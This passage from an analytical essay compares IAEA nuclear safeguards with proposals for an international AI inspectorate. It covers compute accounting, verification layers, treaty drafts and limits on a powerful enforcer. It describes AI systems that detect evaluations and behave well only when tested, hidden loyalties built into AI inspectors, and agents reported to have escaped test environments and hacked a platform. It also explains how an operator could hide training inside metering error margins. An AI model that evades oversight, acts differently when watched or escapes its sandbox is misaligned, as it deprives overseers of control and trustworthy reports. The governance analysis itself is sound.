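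Grossi at first did well, coming second in the Council's seventh informal poll on 30 October 2026 with nine votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth poll, a month later, eight members opposed him, including three permanent members, as Diario Panorama's *Rafael Grossi sigue en carrera por la ONU* reported. The ballots are secret, but Russia and China are only two of the five permanent members, so at least one of the three Western powers that had sponsored the resolution on Iran must have opposed him. If he had hoped that a hard line on Iran would win him united Western support, it did not.

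*Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026) reported on 1 December that seven candidates for UN Secretary-General remained, and that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates were the strongest. The UN Charter has no automatic procedure if the Security Council fails to choose anyone before the post falls vacant at the end of the year, according to Perfil's *Bloqueo en Naciones Unidas* (2026).

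A simple rule would have avoided the suspicion. The agency could require a Director General to step aside before seeking any post that its member governments award, and perhaps to wait a year or two after leaving. This would cause little disruption, because a deputy can run the agency for some months, and a government under investigation would have one less reason to doubt the agency's reports.

An AI enforcer would need a rule like this even more. Its designers could train software inspectors to report only what they observed and to attach evidence to every claim, which might make them more consistent than people. But most of the charges against ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi concerned decisions made above the inspectors' level, such as which file to publish and when. Automation would leave those decisions with whoever ran the enforcer. It could also remove the human staff who might object,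 as some of ElBaradei's staff did when he held back the warhead file.

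## Why did the IAEA not become an inspector of nuclear safety and security?

The IAEA also helps governments prevent nuclear accidents (safety) and protect nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs (security), but it has no general right to inspect how well they do either. If a worker spills plutonium powder at a plant, that is a safety failure. If a gang steals the powder, that is a security failure. If the government takes it for a bomb, that is diversion, which safeguards exist to detect.

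Nuclear safety has had shocks at least as great as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. Both led to proposals for stronger international checks on reactors, but enough governments resisted to keep the checks voluntary.

The agency's founding law treated safety and safeguards almost alike, so it doesn't explain why the agency didn't become a safety inspector. Under Article III of the IAEA Statute, the agency's safety standards apply to its own operations, to projects that use its help, and to anything else a state asks it to cover. Where the agency supplies a project, Article XII lets it prescribe health and safety measures and send inspectors to check them. The NPT later obliged most states to accept safeguards whether or not they wanted the agency's help, but no treaty has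 done the same for safety inspections.

### Chernobyl and the right to be told

The Soviet Union took two days to tell the IAEA officially about the explosion at Chernobyl, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. No IAEA expert had ever inspected the reactor. At a special IAEA session in 1986, Belgium, 2,000 km from the accident, asked for common safety criteria for all nuclear facilities, according to the agency's record. Other members proposed compulsory international inspection, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

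Many governments, including the US government, objected that compulsory standards and inspections would infringe their sovereignty, cost too much and achieve little. The United States also feared that negotiators would settle on the "lowest common denominator". That was a serious worry, because a badly run plant could then advertise that it met the international rules. Even a low minimum might have helped some countries, though. In a 1983 survey, only nine governments told the agency that they had formally endorsed its voluntary standards or made them a regulatory requirement.

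The members also disagreed about funding. Those without nuclear power feared that a safety programme would take money from development aid, and the nuclear-weapon states feared that it would take money from safeguards.

Governments did agree on what to do after an accident. In 1986 they adopted one convention on early notification and another on emergency assistance. Neither deals with how to run a reactor safely. Most nuclear-weapon states also refused to commit to reporting minor accidents with their weapons.

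### Reviews by invitation

The agency relies on peer review to prevent accidents. Since 1983 it has sent Operational Safety Review Teams of ten or more experienced people, many of them managers from other nuclear plants. A team spends about three weeks at a plant, comparing its maintenance, training and emergency planning with good practice elsewhere. The teams' reports were confidential in the early years, and their advice has never been binding.

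The host government has to request the review, and it chooses the reactor. By September 1991 the review teams had visited 61 of the world's 412 power reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). There were also 61 Soviet-designed reactors, and the teams had visited only 13 of them, although the older ones caused the most concern. GAO urged the State Department to let the IAEA choose more of the reactors and to reconsider its own opposition to binding standards.

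Binding obligations came three years later, in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator that licenses plants, inspects them and can suspend their licences. The convention therefore requires inspection, but by the state's own officials. If a state cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to close it, though it may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when deciding how soon.

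The parties meet at least every three years. Each submits a report on its own compliance beforehand, and the others can question it. The debates are confidential, and the IAEA acts as secretariat. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention". Having to defend a weak report to foreign colleagues may give a regulator a stronger case at home for new rules or more staff, but nobody visits the plants to check that the report is true.

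### Fukushima and one plant in ten

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Harvard's Matthew Bunn said in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011) that the IAEA and others had reviewed the site several times, yet its emergency plan turned out to be "completely inadequate". This is evidence against relying on peer review, but also a reason not to expect too much from compulsory inspection, because the same experts might have missed the same faults.

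In June Amano proposed a plan to a conference of ministers, in a speech the IAEA published. The agency would pick about one plant in ten at random for review over three years, because he thought it unrealistic to review all 440 reactors within a few years. Governments would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants. All member states would see the reports, and teams would return to check that operators had acted on them.

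If the target meant a tenth of the reactors, Amano's proposal would have required about 15 reviews a year, roughly double the usual six to eight reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. Each reactor would still have been reviewed only once in thirty years on average, but its operator would not have known when. Amano's proposals had "broad support" at the conference, according to the IAEA (2011), but within three months little of this one remained.

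| Date in 2011 | What states would do |
|---|---|
| June, Amano's speech | Consent in advance to reviews of all their plants, with the agency choosing at random |
| August, earlier draft | "Commit to periodically invite" reviews, and host at least one operational review within three years |
| 29 August, third draft | Be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |
| September, adopted plan | Voluntarily host reviews regularly, with encouragement to host an operational one within three years, starting with older plants |

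Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011), which compared the drafts, reported that diplomats named the United States, India, Pakistan and China among the countries that stressed national responsibility. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), one diplomat also named Russia and Argentina as opponents. Russia had been promoting its own international safety rules that May, so it seems to have objected less to rules than to an agency with authority to police them. The Reuters journalist Dahl reported that Germany, France, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed with the result.

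Two years later Amano said that requests for operational reviews did "not appear to have increased" since the accident (Dalton 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). But in its final report on the plan, the agency reported significantly more interest in peer reviews (IAEA 2015). The report's list of reviews suggests that most of the growth was in other kinds, such as reviews of national regulators. It shows six full reviews of operating plants in the latest year, about the same as in 1991.

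Safety work still went ahead. Every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that had nuclear plants reported on how those plants would withstand extreme natural hazards. Under their own governments' supervision, operators bought mobile generators and pumps to make a flood less likely to leave a reactor without cooling.

### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried to tighten the rules without creating inspectors. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required plant designs to aim to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. The same aim would have applied to existing plants, according to the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015).

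More than half of the world's reactors were then at least 30 years old. The Swiss regulator Hans Wanner said many countries feared "massive additional costs" from upgrading them (Bloomberg, *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*). Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

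Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, chaired the talks. He warned against a two-speed system, in which the stricter rule would bind only some countries, and proposed a political declaration instead. The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus in February 2015. It applies much of the Swiss aim to new plants, but asks only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to old ones, and it is not legally binding. Governments had therefore turned down a stricter common standard even though it would not have involved foreign inspectors.

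### Security and its secrets

The agency began with even less authority over security. The Statute makes it responsible for protecting material from sabotage and seizure only while the agency holds that material. The main security treaty, the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, set levels of protection for civilian material in international transport and required its parties to make nuclear theft a crime.

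After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists might raid a plutonium store or sabotage a reactor. In 2005 the parties agreed to extend the convention to cover civilian material in domestic use and storage, and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Two-thirds of them had to ratify the change, and it took effect only in May 2016. That delay lends some support to what opponents of the Swiss amendment said about parliaments. The amended convention leaves protection entirely to each state and creates no inspectors. It also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's stock of highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

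A government can invite a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which began in the mid-1990s. Foreign specialists compare the country's laws, guards and barriers with international guidance and write a confidential report, and the government decides how to respond. A voluntary fund set up after the 2001 attacks pays for most of the agency's security work, so the programme depends on donors' priorities as well as on invitations.

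Secrecy is a stronger argument against inspecting security than against inspecting safety. Operators who read that another plant's emergency generators stand where a flood would reach them can move their own, but a report that the guards change shift at two in the morning would help a thief. The Convention on Nuclear Safety protects a state's right to withhold information about physical protection. Inspection would still be possible, since safeguards inspectors already handle secrets at enrichment plants. But safeguards inspectors' influence comes largely from telling the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board what is wrong, which security inspectors could hardly do.

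### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Grossi led a team there that September, and agency staff have been at the plant in rotation since. No peer review lasts that long, and none had taken place at a plant occupied by a foreign army.

The staff observe and publicly report on conditions. They also watch for breaches of five principles that Grossi set out in 2023, including that nobody should attack the plant or keep heavy weapons there. The agency has also become a go-between. In June 2026 Grossi's team spent a weekend talking to both sides to keep a local ceasefire in place, and agency staff monitored mine-clearing before the repair of a power line, according to Xinhua's *IAEA oversees mine-clearing ahead of power line repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

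The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. Without external power, the pumps depend on diesel generators, the kind of backup that failed at Fukushima. In September Grossi thanked Russia and Ukraine for a ceasefire that had allowed external power to be restored, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026). By mid-November the plant had again lost all external power, according to APA's *Grossi* (2026).

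The agency's staff cannot order soldiers to leave, decide who runs the plant or insist on seeing a particular room for safety reasons. Russia has at times kept them out of parts of the site. They also need both armies' cooperation to travel there, so either side could stop a visit. In August 2026 Russia's Foreign Ministry accused Ukraine of derailing a visit by Grossi, according to Sputnik's *Ukraine Derails IAEA Chief's Visit to Zaporozhye Nuclear Power Plant* (2026), though that is one side's account.

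Zaporizhzhia is therefore an exception in how long IAEA staff stay and how much they say in public, but they are still there by consent, since Ukraine asked for help and Russia lets them in. Ukraine's safeguards agreement gives them a legal right to be there only when they are checking the plant's nuclear material.

### Why governments accepted one kind of inspection

Cost was a real objection to inspecting every reactor but a weak one to Amano's plan. If each review took ten people three weeks, 15 reviews a year would take about 3,000 person-days, compared with the 14,000 that safeguards inspectors spend in the field each year.

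The power of the states that would have been inspected explains more. In 1991 the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Britain had 245 of the world's 412 power reactors, so a safety inspectorate would have done much of its work in nuclear-weapon states, which safeguards barely cover. But having many reactors did not determine a government's view. France, with more reactors than any country except the United States, wanted stricter international action in 2011, and Britain backed wider peer reviews, according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*.

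Safeguards differ from safety and security mainly because they guard against the government itself. A government that wants a bomb gains from diverting plutonium, so other countries can't simply take its officials' word that it hasn't. No government gains from a meltdown or a theft. Its own people usually suffer first, and its own regulator and police have to prevent it, so other countries mostly need that government to succeed. The state also licenses the plant, and either the state or the operator normally has to pay for any damage. A foreign inspector who could give orders would have some control over the plant without being liable for the damage.

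Relying on governments in this way can be a mistake. Governments also want cheap electricity and dislike embarrassment, and the Soviet Union kept quiet while fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe. GAO recorded that West Germany paid its farmers more than $100 million after the accident. Neighbouring countries had good reason to want more than a government's own report, and Amano's random reviews would have been a modest way to provide more.

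Governments might fear each other's AI accidents as much as each other's intentions. Chernobyl's fallout generally thinned with distance, but a dangerous AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to computers anywhere. Few governments would then be willing to leave safety precautions entirely to their rivals. They would probably want an AI enforcer to look for carelessness as well as cheating, which would give it a broader mandate from the start than the IAEA's inspectors have ever had.

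## What would AI inspectors count in place of nuclear material?

The IAEA can keep to a narrow subject because every nuclear weapon needs material that is scarce and hard to make. An AI inspectorate would need something similar to count. Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" focus on computing hardware, because developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips running for months.

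### Proposals and diplomacy since 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues called for an international body like the IAEA. Researchers had already begun to explore the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the fuller designs. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced systems and monitor whether countries complied, eventually by inspecting data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, would let only countries that complied import the best AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) goes further and proposes chips that block any training run above a set size.

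Governments have done much less. On 22 September 2026, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

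The next day the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced AI systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted systems that would let states assess AI capabilities and verify each other's commitments, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

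The American government opposes anything of the kind. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In February he had said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

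In late September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel is more like the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl than like safeguards. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a new annual dialogue, but neither has inspectors.

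Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is one of the sceptics. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that algorithms were too complex for anyone to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also doubts that a single agency could deal with such varied problems. Both objections are strong against a body overseeing AI in general, but much weaker against one that only counted large collections of chips. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy raised a more awkward problem for counting chips when he told Lenta.ru in October that the spread of the technology is hard to control.

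### Why computation is the favourite

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computation easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Inspectors can detect computation, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of power. Governments can deny it by restricting chip sales. Inspectors can also count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

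Laws already count the operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, but a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and neither created an independent technical way to check them.

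A number of operations converts easily into a number of chips. A leading chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 such chips running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can monitor the electricity supply.

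### Checking what is declared and finding what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides an AI inspector's job into two parts that match the IAEA's tests of correctness and completeness. For correctness, inspectors check that a developer produced a model as it declared and that the model has the required properties. For completeness, they check that known data centres have no unexplained use and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

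| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip logs its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Taps on the links between chips | Devices vetted by both sides compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work and check that all of it adds up to the centre's expected total | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
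| Whistle-blower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Other countries find it hard to check |

The sensor layer is a form of material accountancy, and it has the same difficulty with large plants. If inspectors can estimate a centre's total computation to within 5%, the margin of error in a centre with 100,000 chips equals the output of 5,000 chips. An operator could secretly use that many chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months while staying within the margin.

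Much of the hardware that inspectors would need does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, were the least mature. Such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, while whistle-blower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. An AI inspectorate founded soon would therefore have to rely at first on what people tell it. The IAEA started by checking nuclear material, and gained a broad right to question people only in exceptional cases such as Iraq.

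### Where chips differ from uranium

An inventory can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but it can't reveal that someone copied a trained model, because the original stays where it was. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Counting chips can show where someone might train a model but not where the copies went.

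Chips also have far more legitimate uses than highly enriched uranium. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that sorts workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Capability is even harder to measure. Recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, whereas a kilogram of plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve this. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to count computation, although they call it an indirect measure of risk, because they say tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers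 nobody has thought of.

A limit on training also doesn't cover what people do with a finished model. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. To investigate that, inspectors would need records of what the agents did, because they would learn very little from the size of the original training run.

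### A threshold that has to fall

Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only a few of the newest systems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading developers. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability from becoming widely available, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

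Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed for it halves every year. After three years, the threshold must be one-eighth as high to cover the same ability. The table uses the chip described above. It assumes that ten organisations can assemble enough chips at the start, and that the number of such organisations doubles whenever the required cluster halves in size.

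| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Power | Organisations able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 megawatts | 80 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 0.7 megawatts | 640 |

The last column is only a guess at how ownership spreads, and faster chips would shrink the numbers in the third column. If the meters inside chips take five and a half to eight years to arrive, the computation needed will have fallen by a factor of 45 to 256 by then.

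The halving time is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of about 5 to 14 months. At eight months, the threshold would have to fall eightfold in two years instead of three. The pace may have changed since 2023.

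### From machines to methods and people

An inspectorate could respond by checking smaller and smaller clusters. By the sixth year of the example, it would be inspecting machines that a university department might own. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips running for months, partly to spare smaller users from inspection, so a cluster of 500 chips would fall outside it.

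Inspectors could instead monitor the methods, and they would have to do some of this just to keep the threshold up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. But the experts have to know about that model, and a company with a more efficient method has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Inspectors would then want to see unpublished experiments, read code and question the researchers. They might care as much about a researcher with valuable knowledge changing jobs as about a shipment of chips.

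Nuclear inspectors have rarely needed to go so far. A better design can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb, which is why critics call the IAEA's 8 kg figure too high, but a bomb still takes kilograms of a metal that is very hard to make. The agency has used the same figure for decades. Governments could also cut tritium and dual-use machines from the Additional Protocol and still have inspectors track fissile material, the one ingredient every bomb needs. In AI, research steadily reduces the computing power needed for a given capability, and computing power is what inspectors would count.

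This pressure depends on what governments fear. If they worry only about the newest and most powerful systems, inspectors can follow the largest clusters and ignore older capabilities as they spread. That would give everyone else time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before many people have a model that can exploit them. Following only the largest clusters would not be enough for a capability that stays dangerous no matter how old it is.

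### The case for staying with chips

Belfield's best argument for counting hardware is that few companies make it. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Comparing chips with nuclear equipment is fairer than comparing them with uranium, because uranium ore is common and the hard part is enriching it. Iraq could build much of its enrichment machinery in its own factories, but no country could do the same with leading AI chips at short notice.

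Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium powder. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique number, recording every change of owner and auditing chips at random. Inspectors could treat chips like fuel assemblies, whose count should match the records exactly. If an owner had secretly removed 4,000 of 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who picked 57 serial numbers at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. An owner might substitute dummies, but inspectors could test for these by running a calculation on a chip.

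A registry would not cover chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them, and it would show where a chip is but not what it is being used for. Ansari also warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending, perhaps about as fast as engineers can develop the necessary hardware. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the whole scheme.

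Even so, hardware is the right place for an AI inspectorate to start. Rival governments can check whether a chip is missing, whereas they could argue indefinitely about whether a research idea is dangerous. But the falling threshold makes a mandate limited to chips less useful every year, which would give the inspectorate a legitimate reason to ask for a broader one.

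## Would these limits hold a powerful AI-era enforcer?

Governments could keep the IAEA's mandate narrow because the agency needed their signatures, money and cooperation. An AI enforcer might need these less if it could enter a data centre without permission or switch it off remotely, and if AI systems did most of its inspecting. Any forecast about such an enforcer has to rest on argument, because the IAEA's record only shows what restrained a weak inspectorate run by people.

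### Consent when nobody may leave

The IAEA asks for consent because it cannot force its way in, and governments accepted the agency partly because they could still reject an inspector or leave the NPT.

An enforcer that had to prevent every breach could not offer those terms. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside the NPT or after leaving it, and many people still consider the treaty a success. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They hold this ban to a stricter standard than the NPT. They compare the danger from even one such system to that of a massive nuclear war, so the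 ban would fail if a single country escaped it.

The case for taking away the right to refuse therefore depends on how bad one breach would be. Scher and colleagues start from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book offers far less argument for its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. If a breach would do serious but repairable damage, an enforcer that let states leave could still be worth having.

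Governments would still have to consent once, when they founded the enforcer. The closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Ten years later governments accepted the much weaker IAEA. This is only one case, but it suggests that rivals will agree to a strong enforcer only if they are very frightened. Because they could not refuse later, they would also have to settle the questions that IAEA members argued over for decades before the enforcer began work.

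### Budgets when inspectors are software

The IAEA's verification budget of €171.4 million pays for about 14,000 days in the field and the laboratories and analysts that support them. If an AI system could examine a data centre's records for €10 a day (an invented figure), the same money would buy 17 million days of work a year, equivalent to 47,000 inspectors working every day. A 7% cut would still leave the equivalent of more than 43,000.

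Some costs would remain. Scher and colleagues expect that people would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Governments could limit the enforcer's computing power instead of its budget.

That limit would be hard to keep because the enforcer would supervise the world's supply of AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, a country that breaks the rules may have to give up its hardware. If the enforcer could run its own AI inspectors on those chips, it could add more inspectors each time a country surrendered hardware. The founders would need to require it to destroy surrendered chips or leave them switched off.

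### Staff who can't refuse, leak or resign

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They describe three dangers: the head of an institution might make its AI systems loyal to him personally, someone might build a secret, hard-to-detect loyalty into AI systems, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems.

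All three dangers could arise inside an AI enforcer. Its director could order inspectors to find a pretext against a rival, and software trained to obey would not refuse. The country that supplied the software could hide instructions in it. And an enforcer that used advanced AI for inspections while stopping everyone else from developing it would have sole access to it, which is the third danger.

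The IAEA's history supports only part of this argument. Staff who wanted ElBaradei to report on Iran's warhead file did not get their way, and no director is known to have ordered inspectors to do anything as drastic as helping with a coup. Leaks provide better evidence. Newspapers learned that the United States had spied through UNSCOM, presumably from people who knew about it. AI inspectors would be much less likely to talk to journalists unless someone had designed them to report abuses.

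Human staff also change an institution over time, because they retire, change their minds and bring in new ideas. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AI as capable as people could avoid this drift by storing their goals without error and using AI systems to check each other for changes. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also lists institutions enforced by such AI among developments with extremely persistent effects, although its author is not very confident that they will occur.

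An AI enforcer that never drifted would preserve a narrow mandate as faithfully as a broad one. It would also preserve its founders' mistakes unless someone outside could correct them. If the IAEA had kept to its 1971 habits, for example, it would still be missing secret plants.

### Rival governments on the board

Political control is the limit most likely to survive automation, because it depends on governments distrusting each other and not on who does the inspecting. The United States and China would have strong reasons to watch an AI enforcer closely, since each would want to stop the other from using it as a weapon.

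To do that, they would have to understand what the enforcer was doing. A diplomat can understand what a broken seal is, but may not be able to judge how software inferred a hidden training run from a data centre's power use. Rost argues that oversight assumes the overseer can independently evaluate what he oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable.

Rost rated six arrangements: five existing forms of AI governance and the IAEA model. The qualities that suffered most consistently were whether an arrangement justifies its decisions in terms people can accept and whether those affected can challenge them. The ability to correct or stop an AI system suffered less. Rost was the only rater and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it is right, a board might lose the ability to judge whether to shut down its inspectors while it still had the power to do so.

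Rivalry can also fail as a restraint when the rivals agree. The thirty-five governments on the IAEA's board have different interests and rarely want the same thing from the agency. If two governments controlled an AI enforcer, they could use it against everyone else whenever their interests coincided.

### Inspectors that learn only yes or no

Software inspectors could also be more restrained than human ones. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

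A more capable AI inspector could read a company's code inside a sealed computer, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then erase everything it had seen. A human inspector who has seen a centrifuge design can't deliberately forget it. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand inspections would reveal no more than about 125 characters of text. This would largely address Germany's old fear of losing industrial secrets.

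The restriction has to cover the questions as well as the answers. If an enforcer could ask whether a hidden plant lay in the northern half of Iran, and then keep halving the remaining area, it could locate the plant to within one square kilometre in 21 questions. Iran's fear that inspections could help an attacker choose targets would be fully justified. A treaty would need to fix the list of permitted questions in advance.

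Both sides could also examine an AI inspector before using it and run thousands of trial inspections on data centres with known violations, which nobody could do with a person. But a model that detected the trials could behave well only during them, so a good record would not rule out a hidden loyalty. They would also have to confirm that the data centre was running the version they had examined. For a simple task such as checking whether chips are in use, an ordinary program would be safer than a general-purpose AI system, because experts could read all of its code.

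An inspector whose memory was erased after each visit would also be unable to connect new findings with old ones. The IAEA did this when it linked uranium particles at Marivan to explosives tests it had reported years earlier. Yes-or-no answers work for checking declared chips, but searching for undeclared ones requires patience, memory and judgement, and it is where an inspector has the most discretion.

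AI inspectors could therefore be bound more tightly than human inspectors for part of the job. But whoever controls the software could remove the restriction with one update, whereas a director who wanted to change the habits of several hundred professionals would have to persuade or replace them.

### What a detailed treaty draft provides

The MIRI draft shows how people who want a powerful enforcer would limit it. The draft relies mostly on human inspectors, cameras and intelligence services, so it is more useful for judging an enforcer's power to compel than for judging automation. Scher and colleagues say the text is illustrative and its numbers are guesses, and they accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

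The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware. The restrictions would cover work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, including work on more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from publishing, funding or teaching prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

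Their reason is that the computation needed for a given ability falls, by their estimate, by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one trained at the banned level today. Sixteen H100s can do that many operations in about a week, and nobody would be monitoring them. A ban that covered only hardware would therefore soon fail if research continued. Even so, nuclear inspectors never had power over what physicists could teach, while the draft would give the new body such power from its first day.

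The table compares the draft's main rules with the IAEA's.

| Question | IAEA safeguards | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | A Board of 35 states, without vetoes | A council that starts with the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who can widen the rules? | Each state must accept new legal obligations | The council alone can amend the agreement for everyone |
| Can inspectors enter a suspected site? | Only with the state's agreement | Within 24 hours if the council agrees, up to 20 times a year in each country |
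| Who uses force? | Nobody, under the agency's authority | Any party with "credible evidence", as a last resort |
| Can a state leave? | Yes, on three months' notice | Yes, on 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters |

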